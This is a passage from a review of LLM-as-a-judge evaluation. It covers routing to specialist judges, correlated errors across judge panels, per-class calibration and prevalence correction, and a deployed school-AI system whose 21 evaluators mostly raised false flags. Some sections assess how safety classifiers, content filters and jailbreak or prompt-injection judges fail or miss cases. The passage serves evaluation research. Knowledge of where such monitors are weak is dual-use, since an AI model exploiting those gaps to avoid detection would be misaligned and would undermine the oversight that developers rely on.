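JailbreakBench is a more realistic test, because an existing GPT-4 classifier supplied the routing signal. Adding specialists to the common panel raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3% and the number of calls from 1.9 to 2.3. However, the 95% intervals for the risk overlap: 0.099 to 0.120 with specialists, 0.110 to 0.130 without them, and 0.108 to 0.129 for the best single judge. The search added a specialist in only four of the ten splits for responses the classifier labeled safe, and in only two for those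 it labeled unsafe.

Ordinary selection methods often did as well as choosing judges for these roles. On GSM8K reasoning, where judges decide whether the working in a solution is valid, a panel of similar cost chosen without the roles had a risk of 0.211, against 0.214 for the judges chosen with them. Such panels also did slightly better on RewardBench and MATH-500, but worse on LLMBar, JailbreakBench and MBPP. The MBPP task is to spot programs that pass the public tests but fail hidden ones.

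### Unstable routes

A specialist that does well on a slice in one audit sample should also do well on it in another. Zhu and colleagues tested this by halving the number of labels. The plans built from half and all of the labels shared only 25% of their calls on LLMBar and 24% on JailbreakBench (calls in both plans divided by calls in either). Yet accuracy barely changed. With half the labels, it was 73.7% on LLMBar and 85.7% on JailbreakBench.

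Stable accuracy with changing specialists suggests that the choice of specialist mattered little. On LLMBar, DeepSeek and Prometheus, the common pair, were chosen in eight and seven of the ten half-size samples, respectively. Only one route appeared in at least five of the samples. Too few labels can also lower accuracy, as on MBPP, where it fell from 99.0% to 96.8% and the plans shared 8% of their calls.

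Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping only the calls that recur in at least half of the splits. With all the labels, this rule keeps the common pair and three routes on LLMBar. On JailbreakBench it keeps one common judge and no specialists, so a developer who followed it would not use the routing that produced the 85.3%.

Plans can also fail when the mix of cases changes. A plan built mostly on LLMBar's natural pairs did not suit a mostly adversarial batch, although a plan built mostly on adversarial pairs transferred well to a mostly natural one. A shift from natural to adversarial cases is more likely in practice, because developers often collect audit labels before anyone tries to fool the system. The slice labels stay correct after such a shift, but the audit set contains too few cases from the slice that is now common.

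### Models trained for one kind of fault

These specialists were mostly general models selected after the fact. Training a judge for its task is a stronger version of the idea. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared five such models with Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model similar in size to most of them. Prometheus 2 is trained to score answers against user-supplied criteria. Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma are trained to filter undesired content.

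One person labelled the 534 test items, which covered eight categories. The filters judged only the six categories of undesired content, such as illegal activity, personal information and damage to a brand. Every specialised model had a lower average F1 than the general model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ShieldGemma models did about as well as random guessing, although one of them has 27 billion parameters. Prometheus 2 beat the general model only on personal information.

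Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5-7B in four of the six categories within its intended use, a better result than its average suggests. Each category has only 34 to 113 items, so this is weak evidence about any single one, but it fits the usual expectation that training for a task helps on that task and can hurt on others. A filter that performs at chance outside its own class therefore needs a much more accurate router than a general model with a special prompt does.

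The test format also put some specialists at a disadvantage. Biskupski and Kleber asked for a two-way verdict, but Prometheus 2 was trained on a different output format and relies on reference answers, which were often missing. The filters work only with their own labels and do not follow additional instructions well. A developer fitting these models to a custom error class would face the same difficulties, but these difficulties do not show that a model trained on that exact class would do worse than a general one.

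### One judge per criterion

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) assigned a separate judge to each of five regulatory criteria: privacy, human oversight, manipulation, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and transparency. Four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, answered four yes-or-no questions about each of 49 chatbot responses. Dussert ran the test three times, with the questions in a different order each time.

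The best single judge, phi4-mini, agreed with the expected answers 69.1% of the time. Using the best model for each criterion raised agreement to 72.6%. Qwen3-1.7B judged transparency and human oversight, and phi4-mini judged the other three criteria. Nearly all of the gain came from the ten transparency cases, on which Qwen3-1.7B scored 66.7% and phi4-mini 50.0%.

Dussert chose the judges on the same cases that measured them, so the 3.5-point gain is an overestimate. The three runs, each with a different question order, allow a partial check. A panel made up of the best judge for each criterion in the first run would use Gemma3-4B for transparency, Qwen3-1.7B for human oversight and phi4-mini for the rest. This panel beats phi4-mini alone by 6.1 points on that run, but by only 0.6 points with the questions reversed and 2.0 points with the third order. All three runs use the same cases, so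 the lead on new cases could be smaller still.

Question order had a larger effect than specialisation. Phi4-mini's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% with the first order to 52.5% with the third, and Gemma3-4B's agreement on transparency fell from 80.0% to 55.6% when the questions were reversed. Dussert estimates the uncertainty for each criterion at plus or minus 15 to 30 points.

The same study is weak evidence that specialised criteria help on harder prompts. Dussert compared the scores judges gave using criteria written for a domain with those they gave using general quality criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores under the domain criteria were 0.006 lower on easy prompts, 0.025 higher on medium ones, 0.034 higher on adversarial ones and 0.057 higher on hard ones. Dussert calls this a gain from specialisation, but no one compared the judges' scores with correct labels. Higher scores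 on hard prompts might mean that the domain criteria are more accurate, or only that they are more lenient.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges can correct errors only if the judges err on different cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often they do. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

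Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err on the same cases. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

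The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where judges had the same error rates but erred independently, it was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one. The best single judge roughly matched the vote here, at 71.8%, and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two similar datasets and by 2.8 points on RewardBench. A developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge.

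Ambiguous cases explain part of the overlap in errors, because judges who share a reasonable minority reading all count as wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Using models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and 0.44 between judges from the same developer, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

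Some of the judges' shared errors appear to come from a shared low threshold for "contradiction". When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistaken verdicts were "contradiction", though only 16.5% of the pairs had that label. If every judge's threshold is too low, a vote among them keeps the bias, but a correction for that class could reduce it, even with a single judge.

LLM judges also share errors with Jev, the text-free model used in the cascades described earlier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven rating tasks with the verdicts of three LLM judges. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the figure would be about 50%. More expensive models from the same developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. The same comparison for the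 Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, gave 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

These labels are also open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on tasks with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also tended to give lower ratings than people did, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, all the judges lacked the same instructions and a better prompt could help them all, though the study did not test this.

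### Selecting judges or keeping them all

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping weak judges when the developer wants good probabilities and has labels for calibration, although overlapping errors seem to favour a small panel. In theory, more verdicts cannot raise the risk if the developer knows exactly how to use them. Zhu and colleagues' result on the conditional gain expresses the same principle. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way questions is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts.

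Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with panels of the three, five or ten most accurate judges on four benchmarks. Both kinds of panel weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled cases and then adjusted the combined probability. Before the adjustment, the smaller panels did better. On JudgeBench, the panel of three was right on 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After the adjustment, the full panel had the lower log loss, a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability, in 11 of 12 comparisons. On JudgeBench, its loss was 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the panel of five.

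Those losses are suspiciously low. A log loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98% every time, yet this panel picked the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. Adjusting a score changes the probability attached to it but adds no information about which answer is right. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value, for instance because the better answer was always coded as 1. The adjustment could then produce a low loss by giving that value a high probability, largely regardless of the judges' scores. If so, the small differences in loss are weak evidence about whether weak judges help.

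Zhu and colleagues' results are better evidence for keeping every judge, since their best regressions on all the verdicts had the lowest risk in nearly every comparison. But when they added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel, a method that treats judges as independent annotators counted the repeated vote as new evidence. Its risk rose from 0.206 to 0.286, worse than predicting 50% for every case. The selection procedure ignored the copies, and its risk and cost stayed the same.

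### Specialists that share one base model

Many developers would build specialists by giving one model a different prompt for each error class. No experiment here measures how strongly the errors of such specialists correlate. Kohli reworded the prompt but gave all nine judges the same new wording. The correlation stayed at 0.39, so the overlap did not come from one particular prompt, but the correlation might differ if each judge had different instructions.

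Zhu and colleagues gave five models two prompts each on LLMBar, one asking for structured output and the other for a single letter. The best of these ten judges was right 61.3% of the time. Selecting and routing the judges raised accuracy to 71.4% with an average of 3.6 calls, while a regression on all ten reached 68.6% but had a lower risk. Some prompt variants were selected as specialists. But the two prompts differed in output format, not in the error class they targeted, and the pool contained five models, so much of the gain may come from combining models.

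Shared errors matter less when each case goes to only one specialist. The specialist has to beat the general prompt on its own class, but it makes no difference whether the other specialists would have made the same mistakes. Overlap matters when one judge has to catch another's errors. Assuming independent errors, the earlier example of sending each case to two specialists reached 82% accuracy, against 80% for the general judge. If the two specialists' errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow, accuracy falls to 79.6%, and the extra calls give no improvement over the general judge.

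Returning a case to the same model with a general prompt has the same weakness. Biskupski and Kleber asked six models to review their own first verdicts, and F1 fell for nearly all combinations of model and prompt. The drop was only 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and larger for small models. Asking a model to check its own work therefore doesn't replace new evidence or a different judge.

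*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* comes closest to testing the effect of splitting one judge's work into separate prompts. It gave LLM judges either a whole rubric at once or one criterion per call, with the same wording. With whole rubrics, the judges repeated 96.8% of Jev's most confident errors, and their accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in 7 of 27 comparisons. With single criteria, the figures were 96.0% and 8 of 27. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Splitting a prompt seems to change little if the parts contain nothing that wasn't in the whole prompt.

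A specialist prompt can help by adding material such as a sharper definition, labelled examples or a search result. In a small trial by Dussert, five labelled examples per criterion raised phi4-mini's overall agreement by 8.3 points, more than twice the gain from assigning criteria to different models. Adding examples left Qwen3-1.7B's overall agreement almost unchanged, because it rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection and fell by 30 on human oversight. A developer would therefore have to test the added material separately for each class, and could then also put whatever helps into a general judge's prompt.

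## Correcting one general judge class by class

A developer can keep one general judge and correct its output separately for each class instead of building specialists. The judge reads each case once, and a short program adjusts its score or moves the cutoff. If the request already names the class, the system needs no router and cannot send a case to the wrong judge.

### A cutoff or a curve for each class

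The simplest correction gives each class its own cutoff. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) uses a common procedure to do this for classifiers that detect which human values a sentence expresses. For each value, it tests every cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on validation data. Among the cutoffs with a precision of at least 0.40, it keeps the one with the highest recall and uses it unchanged on the test data. It doesn't apply the procedure to prompted language models because they return labels without probabilities.

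A calibration curve for each class needs more labels but is more flexible. It converts each raw score into the fraction of audit cases at that score that were faulty. The developer can then apply the cost formula to the converted scores, without refitting the curve if false accusations become more serious.

A fitted cutoff can help even with few labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used Jev, the model that returns probabilities without writing text, as a general detector of alignment failures. On 16 benchmarks whose labels came from an LLM judge, the median F1 was 0.767 with a cutoff of 0.5, 0.825 with a cutoff fitted to each benchmark, and 0.819 with one fitted on ten labels. The median gain per benchmark from fitting was 0.052, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.126.

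Ten labels were more useful on these benchmarks than they would usually be, because faults were common. Flagging every item gave a median F1 of 0.595, which implies that about 42% of items were faulty, so ten random labels would include about four faulty items. If only 1% of items were faulty, ten random labels would usually include none.

Choosing a cutoff to maximize F1 can also make a detector useless. On one benchmark where 94% of the items were positive, the fitted cutoff raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.969, which is the same score a detector would get by flagging every item.

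When a judge returns only a few distinct scores, a threshold can divide the cases in only a few ways. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of how to limit false positives, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct scores, which allow at most 12 divisions into flagged and passed cases. The target was a false-positive rate of 1%, but the raw threshold gave 4%. Two standard calibration methods, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, left this rate unchanged because they preserve the order of the scores, and the threshold still fell between the same two adjacent scores. A more cautious threshold, set by conformal prediction, kept the rate below 1% for all three tested models on data from familiar sources.

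Separate cutoffs therefore work when the developer knows the class, the judge returns graded scores, and those scores separate faulty cases from sound ones within the class. GPT-5.5's scores do not separate them for uncertain and fabricated citations.

### Correcting scores within groups

A cutoff for each class treats all cases in a class alike. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* introduces CaLLM, a method that automatically finds finer groups and corrects the judge's confidence within each. In four steps, it applies multicalibration to judges that choose the better of two answers.

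1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and states its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding. The program subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. These describe how the answers differ and leave out what they have in common.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad receives these numbers and the judge's confidence. Using cases with human labels, it builds decision trees that pick out groups where the confidence is too high or too low, and learns a correction for each.
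4. For a new case, the trees turn the judge's confidence into a corrected one. The first answer wins if the corrected confidence is at least 50%.

The experiments used five datasets of 709 to 73,900 answer pairs each. They measured the error in groups defined by the answers' position, their relative length, and whether they came from the judge's own model family. To compute the error in a group, one sorts its cases by score, keeps a running total of the gaps between outcome and score, and takes the range of that total as a percentage of the group's size. The table gives the error in the worst group of each kind for the two largest datasets and the smallest.

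| Dataset (pairs) | Groups | Raw judge | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (73,900) | Position | 12.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| PKU (73,900) | Length | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| ArenaExpl (53,800) | Position | 16.1% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| ArenaExpl (53,800) | Length | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ArenaExpl (53,800) | Model family | 16.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| MT-Bench (709) | Position | 15.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
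| MT-Bench (709) | Length | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| MT-Bench (709) | Model family | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.6% |

Across the datasets, CaLLM reduced the error by a median of about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias. Other methods for removing these biases, such as asking the judge twice with the answers swapped, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. On all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, CaLLM also had a lower error than temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fit one correction to all cases.

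The gains on MT-Bench look small partly because there was little measurable error to remove. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of roughly 10% by chance in test samples of that size, compared with about 1% on PKU.

CaLLM reduced errors within groups even when the groups were not named in its input. On PKU, decision trees identified a pair's position group from the embedding correctly only half the time, yet the position error still fell by more than three-quarters. The paper proves that a group is protected if the embedding captures either its membership or the pattern of the judge's errors in it. Naming the groups in the input lowered the error further on all 14 combinations, with the largest average reduction, about 32%, for length.

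Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. It can change only when a correction moves the judge's confidence across 50%, which reverses the verdict. Suppose the judge is 45% confident in the first answer in 100 cases, and the correction raises this to 60%. If 60% is right, reversing the verdicts fixes 60 mistakes and creates 40 new ones, for a net gain of 20 correct verdicts.

Temperature and Platt scaling account for only about 1.4 of the 4.6 points. Much of the rest probably comes from the embedding, which gives MCGrad information about the answers that isn't in the judge's confidence. CaLLM can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration, which a new cutoff can't do.

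Applying these results to error classes requires some caution, because position, length and model family are attributes of the answers, not kinds of error. An error class can serve as another named group if the developer knows it in advance, but not if the class is itself the verdict, such as "fabricated". The experiments also cover only choices between two answers, so they provide no direct evidence about a judge with three verdicts.

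The error bound for a named group is looser when the group is rare, because the permitted error grows with the inverse square root of the group's share of cases. If the judge's scores are spread the same way in both groups, the bound for a group that makes up 0.25% of cases is ten times as loose as the bound for one that makes up 25%. CaLLM also needs many labels, since each correction was fitted on four-fifths of the dataset, or about 59,000 pairs for PKU.

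### Correcting rates instead of verdicts

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how common each fault is, for example to decide which one to work on next. The judge's error rates on an audit set are then enough to correct the totals. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. With faults as the positive cases, it is

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

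Suppose a judge checks 1,000 outputs for each of two faults.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Outputs flagged | 135 | 107 |
| Faulty outputs, corrected | 100 | 150 |

The formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 10% for class A and (0.107 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.58 = 15% for class B, so fault B is more common even though the raw counts are higher for A. If we pool the error rates of both classes, using the average sensitivity of 0.75 and average specificity of 0.965, the formula gives 14% for A and 10% for B, which is the same wrong order as the raw counts. When a judge's error rates depend on some feature of the cases, Lee and colleagues advise correcting each group separately and then averaging.

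The correction changes the total for a class but not the individual verdicts. In class B, the judge flags 107 outputs, of which 90 are faulty and 17 are not, and it misses another 60 faulty outputs. The corrected total shows that there are 43 more faulty outputs than flags, but not which flags are wrong or which unflagged outputs are faulty. A specialist with better discrimination could find some of the missed faults.

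The same method works for a judge with several verdicts if we use the inverse of its whole confusion matrix. Suppose a batch of citations is 90% real, 5% uncertain and 5% fabricated. At the error rates Li, Lin and Ma measured for GPT-5.5, the judge would label 1.9% uncertain and 13.3% fabricated. Multiplying the judged shares by the inverse matrix recovers the true 5% for both classes.

In practice the matrix has to be estimated, which is hard for rare categories. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six recommendations, and used 200 labelled papers to correct its counts. Averaged over ten runs, the correction improved the estimate for "weak accept" from 312 papers to 265, against a true count of 250, and the estimate for "strong reject" from 40 to 54, against a true count of 50. Judging by the standard errors, however, a single corrected estimate for "strong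 reject" typically varied by about 12 papers, more than the original error of 10. For the rarest categories, one corrected estimate was therefore no more reliable than the judge's raw count. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming a simpler pattern of errors.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, measures how far the judge's average verdict is from the truth on the audit set and subtracts that gap from its average on the new cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this gives more precise estimates than the confusion-matrix correction when both sets come from the same distribution. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it grades a system that is right half the time, with 200 labels and unlimited judged answers, their formulas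 give a 95% margin of error of ±6.0 points for prediction-powered inference and ±8.9 for the confusion-matrix correction. Averaging the 200 labels alone gives ±6.9.

The confusion-matrix correction works better when the fault rate differs between the new cases and the audit set. If 75% of the answers in the audit set are correct, this judge's errors cancel out there, so prediction-powered inference subtracts nothing. It would report 60% for the system that is right half the time. The confusion-matrix correction would still give 50%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

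A judge has to be quite accurate before its sensitivity or specificity is worth estimating to correct its results. Lee and colleagues compared their correction with simply averaging the human labels. Their condition for preferring the correction implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the cases are faulty, and 96% when only 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

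Graded scores can make better use of the same labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), calibrating GPT-4o-mini's scores gave errors 93% lower than converting them to yes-or-no verdicts and applying the confusion-matrix correction. The comparison covered separate sets of verbose, terse and contrarian answers. Each label in the study cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score.

### When error rates do not carry over

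Correcting one group of cases with error rates from another can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to multiple-choice benchmark questions. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

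On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Confusion matrix shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate confusion matrices | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Separate prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

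The shared correction made the wrong conclusion much stronger. The formula divides by J, so when J is 0.09, a one-point error in the judge's measured rates becomes an error of about 11 points in the result. Using separate matrices removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference at least got the direction right, because it relies more on the labels when the judge is poor.

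The answers in this experiment are grouped by the model that wrote them, but the arithmetic is the same for error classes. A developer should therefore measure J in each class before correcting that class's totals. A low J also means the judge discriminates poorly near its current cutoff.

### The labels each class needs

Every correction in this section depends on error rates or scores from an audit set, and the number of labels needed grows with the number of classes. If a judge's measured sensitivity is s on n faulty cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

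| Faulty cases labelled in the class | Margin around a sensitivity of 0.90 | Total for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 500 |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 2,000 |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 5,000 |

Comparing two classes takes even more labels, because both measurements are uncertain. If the judge catches 90% of faults in one class and 80% in another, with 50 faulty cases in each, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of about 14. The developer can't yet tell whether the judge's catch rate differs between the classes. With 500 faulty cases in each, the margin falls to about 4.

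Finding the faulty cases may take more work than labelling them. If a fault occurs in 1% of outputs, a developer has to check about 5,000 random outputs to find 50 examples. A developer who checks only flagged outputs finds faults sooner, but cannot measure the judge's sensitivity without the faults it missed. Planting faults avoids the search, though a judge may catch planted faults more or less easily than natural ones.

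Labeling sound outputs matters too, especially where faults are rare. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Measuring specificity on 50 sound outputs adds an uncertainty of ±6.8 points to the corrected fault rate, which is more than the 5% being estimated. Measuring sensitivity on 50 faulty outputs adds only ±0.5 points. Developers should therefore label mostly sound outputs to estimate how common a fault is, but faulty outputs to estimate how many faults the judge misses.

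*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. The test adjusts the limit for the judge's errors, and the failure rate the judge reports must fall below the adjusted limit by a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. In simulations with 100 labels and 10,000 judged cases, every practical method recognised safe systems less often than an ideal test given the judge's true error rates, because the large number of judged cases could not make up for the shortage of labels.

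### Sharing labels between classes

Between one correction for all classes and a separate one for each lies partial pooling, which moves each class's estimate toward the overall average. The fewer labels a class has, the further its estimate moves. A simple version is

estimate = (n × class rate + κ × overall rate) / (n + κ),

where n is the number of labelled cases in the class. The constant κ is large when the judge performs similarly in all classes and small when it doesn't. Suppose overall sensitivity is 85% and κ is 20. If the judge caught 6 of 10 faults in a rare class, the estimate is 77%. If it caught 120 of 200, the estimate is 62%, because the larger sample outweighs the average.

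Partial pooling usually lowers the average error over all classes but can hide a serious weakness in one. If the judge catches only 60% of faults in the rare class, a pooled estimate of 77% is too optimistic. When a rare fault is dangerous, the developer should collect more examples of it instead of relying on its resemblance to other faults.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) instead pool classes that behave alike, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*. Like other forms of conformal prediction, their method returns a set of possible labels, so it works even when the class is what the judge must decide. With one threshold for all 1,000 kinds of image and a target of 90%, the sets included the true label 89.8% of the time overall, but 50.8% of the time for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

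A separate threshold for each class guarantees 90% coverage on average over possible audit sets, but coverage with any particular audit set can be lower. With ten audit examples of a class, there is about an 11% chance that the prediction sets will include that class less than 80% of the time when it is the correct label. With fewer than nine, the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by adding that label to every prediction set.

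Clustering is a compromise that groups classes with similar score distributions, using part of the labelled data, and then sets one threshold per group on the rest. Classes with too few examples to place in a group share a threshold based on all classes. The table shows the results on the 1,000 kinds of image. The gap is the average distance between a class's inclusion rate and 90%, and the size is the average number of labels in a set.

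| Examples per class | One threshold: gap, size | One per class: gap, size | One per cluster: gap, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 7.7 points, 354.4 | 4.9 points, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 5.4 points, 23.0 | 3.9 points, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 | 3.4 points, 5.1 | 3.1 points, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 2.8 points, 4.2 | 2.8 points, 2.7 |

Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, and one threshold per cluster of classes when classes average about 20 to 75 examples. A separate threshold for each class is a good choice for any mix of classes once the rarest has at least 100. They warn that these boundaries depend on the data, and they tested only on images.

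Few judges have enough error classes for automatic clustering. With five classes and 50 examples in each, Ding and colleagues' default settings would leave too few examples for clustering, so every class would get the same threshold. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also groups classes by a known hierarchy, which suits a short list of classes better. For instance, a developer could pool invented page numbers with invented volume numbers and keep both separate from invented papers.

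Specialists also need labels. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) trains several detectors on different datasets, and a score of 0.6 from one need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Each detector therefore needs its own threshold, fitted on held-out labels, before the system can average their scores.

A developer can test several specialists on one set of labelled cases, but measuring the harm from wrong routes takes additional labels. If the router sends 10% of a class's cases to the wrong specialist, finding 50 misrouted cases means labelling about 500 from that class, ten times as many as needed for a rough estimate of the general judge's sensitivity.

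## What deployed systems with separate evaluators show

A developer can avoid routing by running every evaluator on every case. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes such a system at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month. The system has 21 evaluators, each an LLM judge with a rubric for one fault, such as mishandling a student in distress, praising excessively, or breaking off mid-response. Each returns pass or fail with a short explanation. The evaluators run after the conversation, and analysts use their flags to decide whether to change the product. A separate system screens conversations as they happen.

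### A flood of false flags

Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second LLM judge re-examined every flag and found no support for 94% of them. Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which is right, but a later audit also found that nearly all the flags were false.

The audit used a benchmark of 2,482 invented requests, all answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that stage, each of the 21 evaluators had its own rubric, but all used one run of Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. Five evaluators produced 84% of the flags. The evaluator for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of all responses, while 13 others each flagged about 2% or less.

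Separate evaluators therefore did not prevent miscalibration. A separate rubric gives each class its own threshold, but someone still has to set it correctly. The original rubric for excessive praise, for example, failed any response with three praising phrases in a short span, including warm responses that praised specific strengths and then corrected the student's work. Other rubrics had long checklists on which any single item was enough to fail a response. Real faults were also so rare that, even at a modest false-alarm rate, false alarms would have far outnumbered them.

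### Three changes at once

The MagicSchool team first changed its evaluators to judge a response up to five times with the same model and rubric, and to flag it only if every run fails it. An evaluator stops at the first pass, so most responses need about one call. The rule makes a response harder to flag. If the runs are independent, a response with a 50% chance of failing each run has a 3% chance of failing all five, and one with a 90% chance has a 59% chance. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of AI-written database queries, does the reverse and accepts a query only when every judge agrees, which makes rejection easier.

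The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator. They kept Sonnet 4.5 for twelve, switched eight to GPT-5.4, and switched one to the cheaper Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did best on checklist-like tasks, such as verifying mathematics or the structure of a response.

Finally, the team made most of the rubrics more lenient. Depending on the evaluator, a failure now has to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be evident from the response as a whole. A response fails the praise rubric only if it contains at least five phrases of praise and the praise crowds out the educational content. The team also made the wording for priority faults stricter in nine rubrics.

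The team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator, to check that the evaluators still caught serious faults. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the AI comments only on the writing. The table shows the results for seven evaluators.

| Fault | Judge after the changes | Benchmark responses flagged | Severe failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow reasoning | Sonnet 4.5, 5 runs | 54.71% → 0.12% | 96.5% → 100% |
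| AI-style writing | Sonnet 4.5, 4 runs | 43.71% → 0.04% | 100% → 100% |
| Language above grade level | GPT-5.4, 1 run | 11.28% → 0.00% | 100% → 100% |
| False factual claim | GPT-5.4, 1 run | 1.93% → 0.04% | 100% → 100% |
| Incomplete response | GPT-5.4, 5 runs | 3.51% → 0.81% | 93.3% → 100% |
| Malformed response | GPT-5.4, 1 run | 1.97% → 0.64% | 91.3% → 100% |
| Mathematical error | GPT-5.4, 5 runs | 0.32% → 0.40% | 73.3% → 100% |

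Across all 21 evaluators, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision per flag therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, and false flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45. The evaluators caught every severe failure, including kinds that eight of them had sometimes missed. Twenty of the 45 remaining false flags came from the evaluator for incomplete responses. (A note in the paper calls those 20 flags correct, but then the correct flags would exceed the total of 43.)

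These figures probably make the new system look better than it is. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 responses it used to measure them. It also audited the first set of flags partly with fixed rules, which may have dismissed some real faults and made the starting precision look too low, but audited the second set entirely by hand. Nobody labelled the responses that no evaluator flagged, so the share of ordinary faults missed is unknown. The severe failures are deliberately obvious, and catching all 12 in the smallest group is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%.

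### Which change did the work

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, so the effect of choosing a model for each evaluator is mostly unknown. They did test repeated runs with a fixed rubric, and requiring three failures instead of one cut the flags from three evaluators by about 40% on average. If every flagged response had the same chance of failing a run, that chance would be about 77%. Most false flags would then recur on a second run of the same judge, and no moderate number of repeats would remove 99% of them. From the team's records, they conclude that the rubric changes accounted for most of the overall effect.

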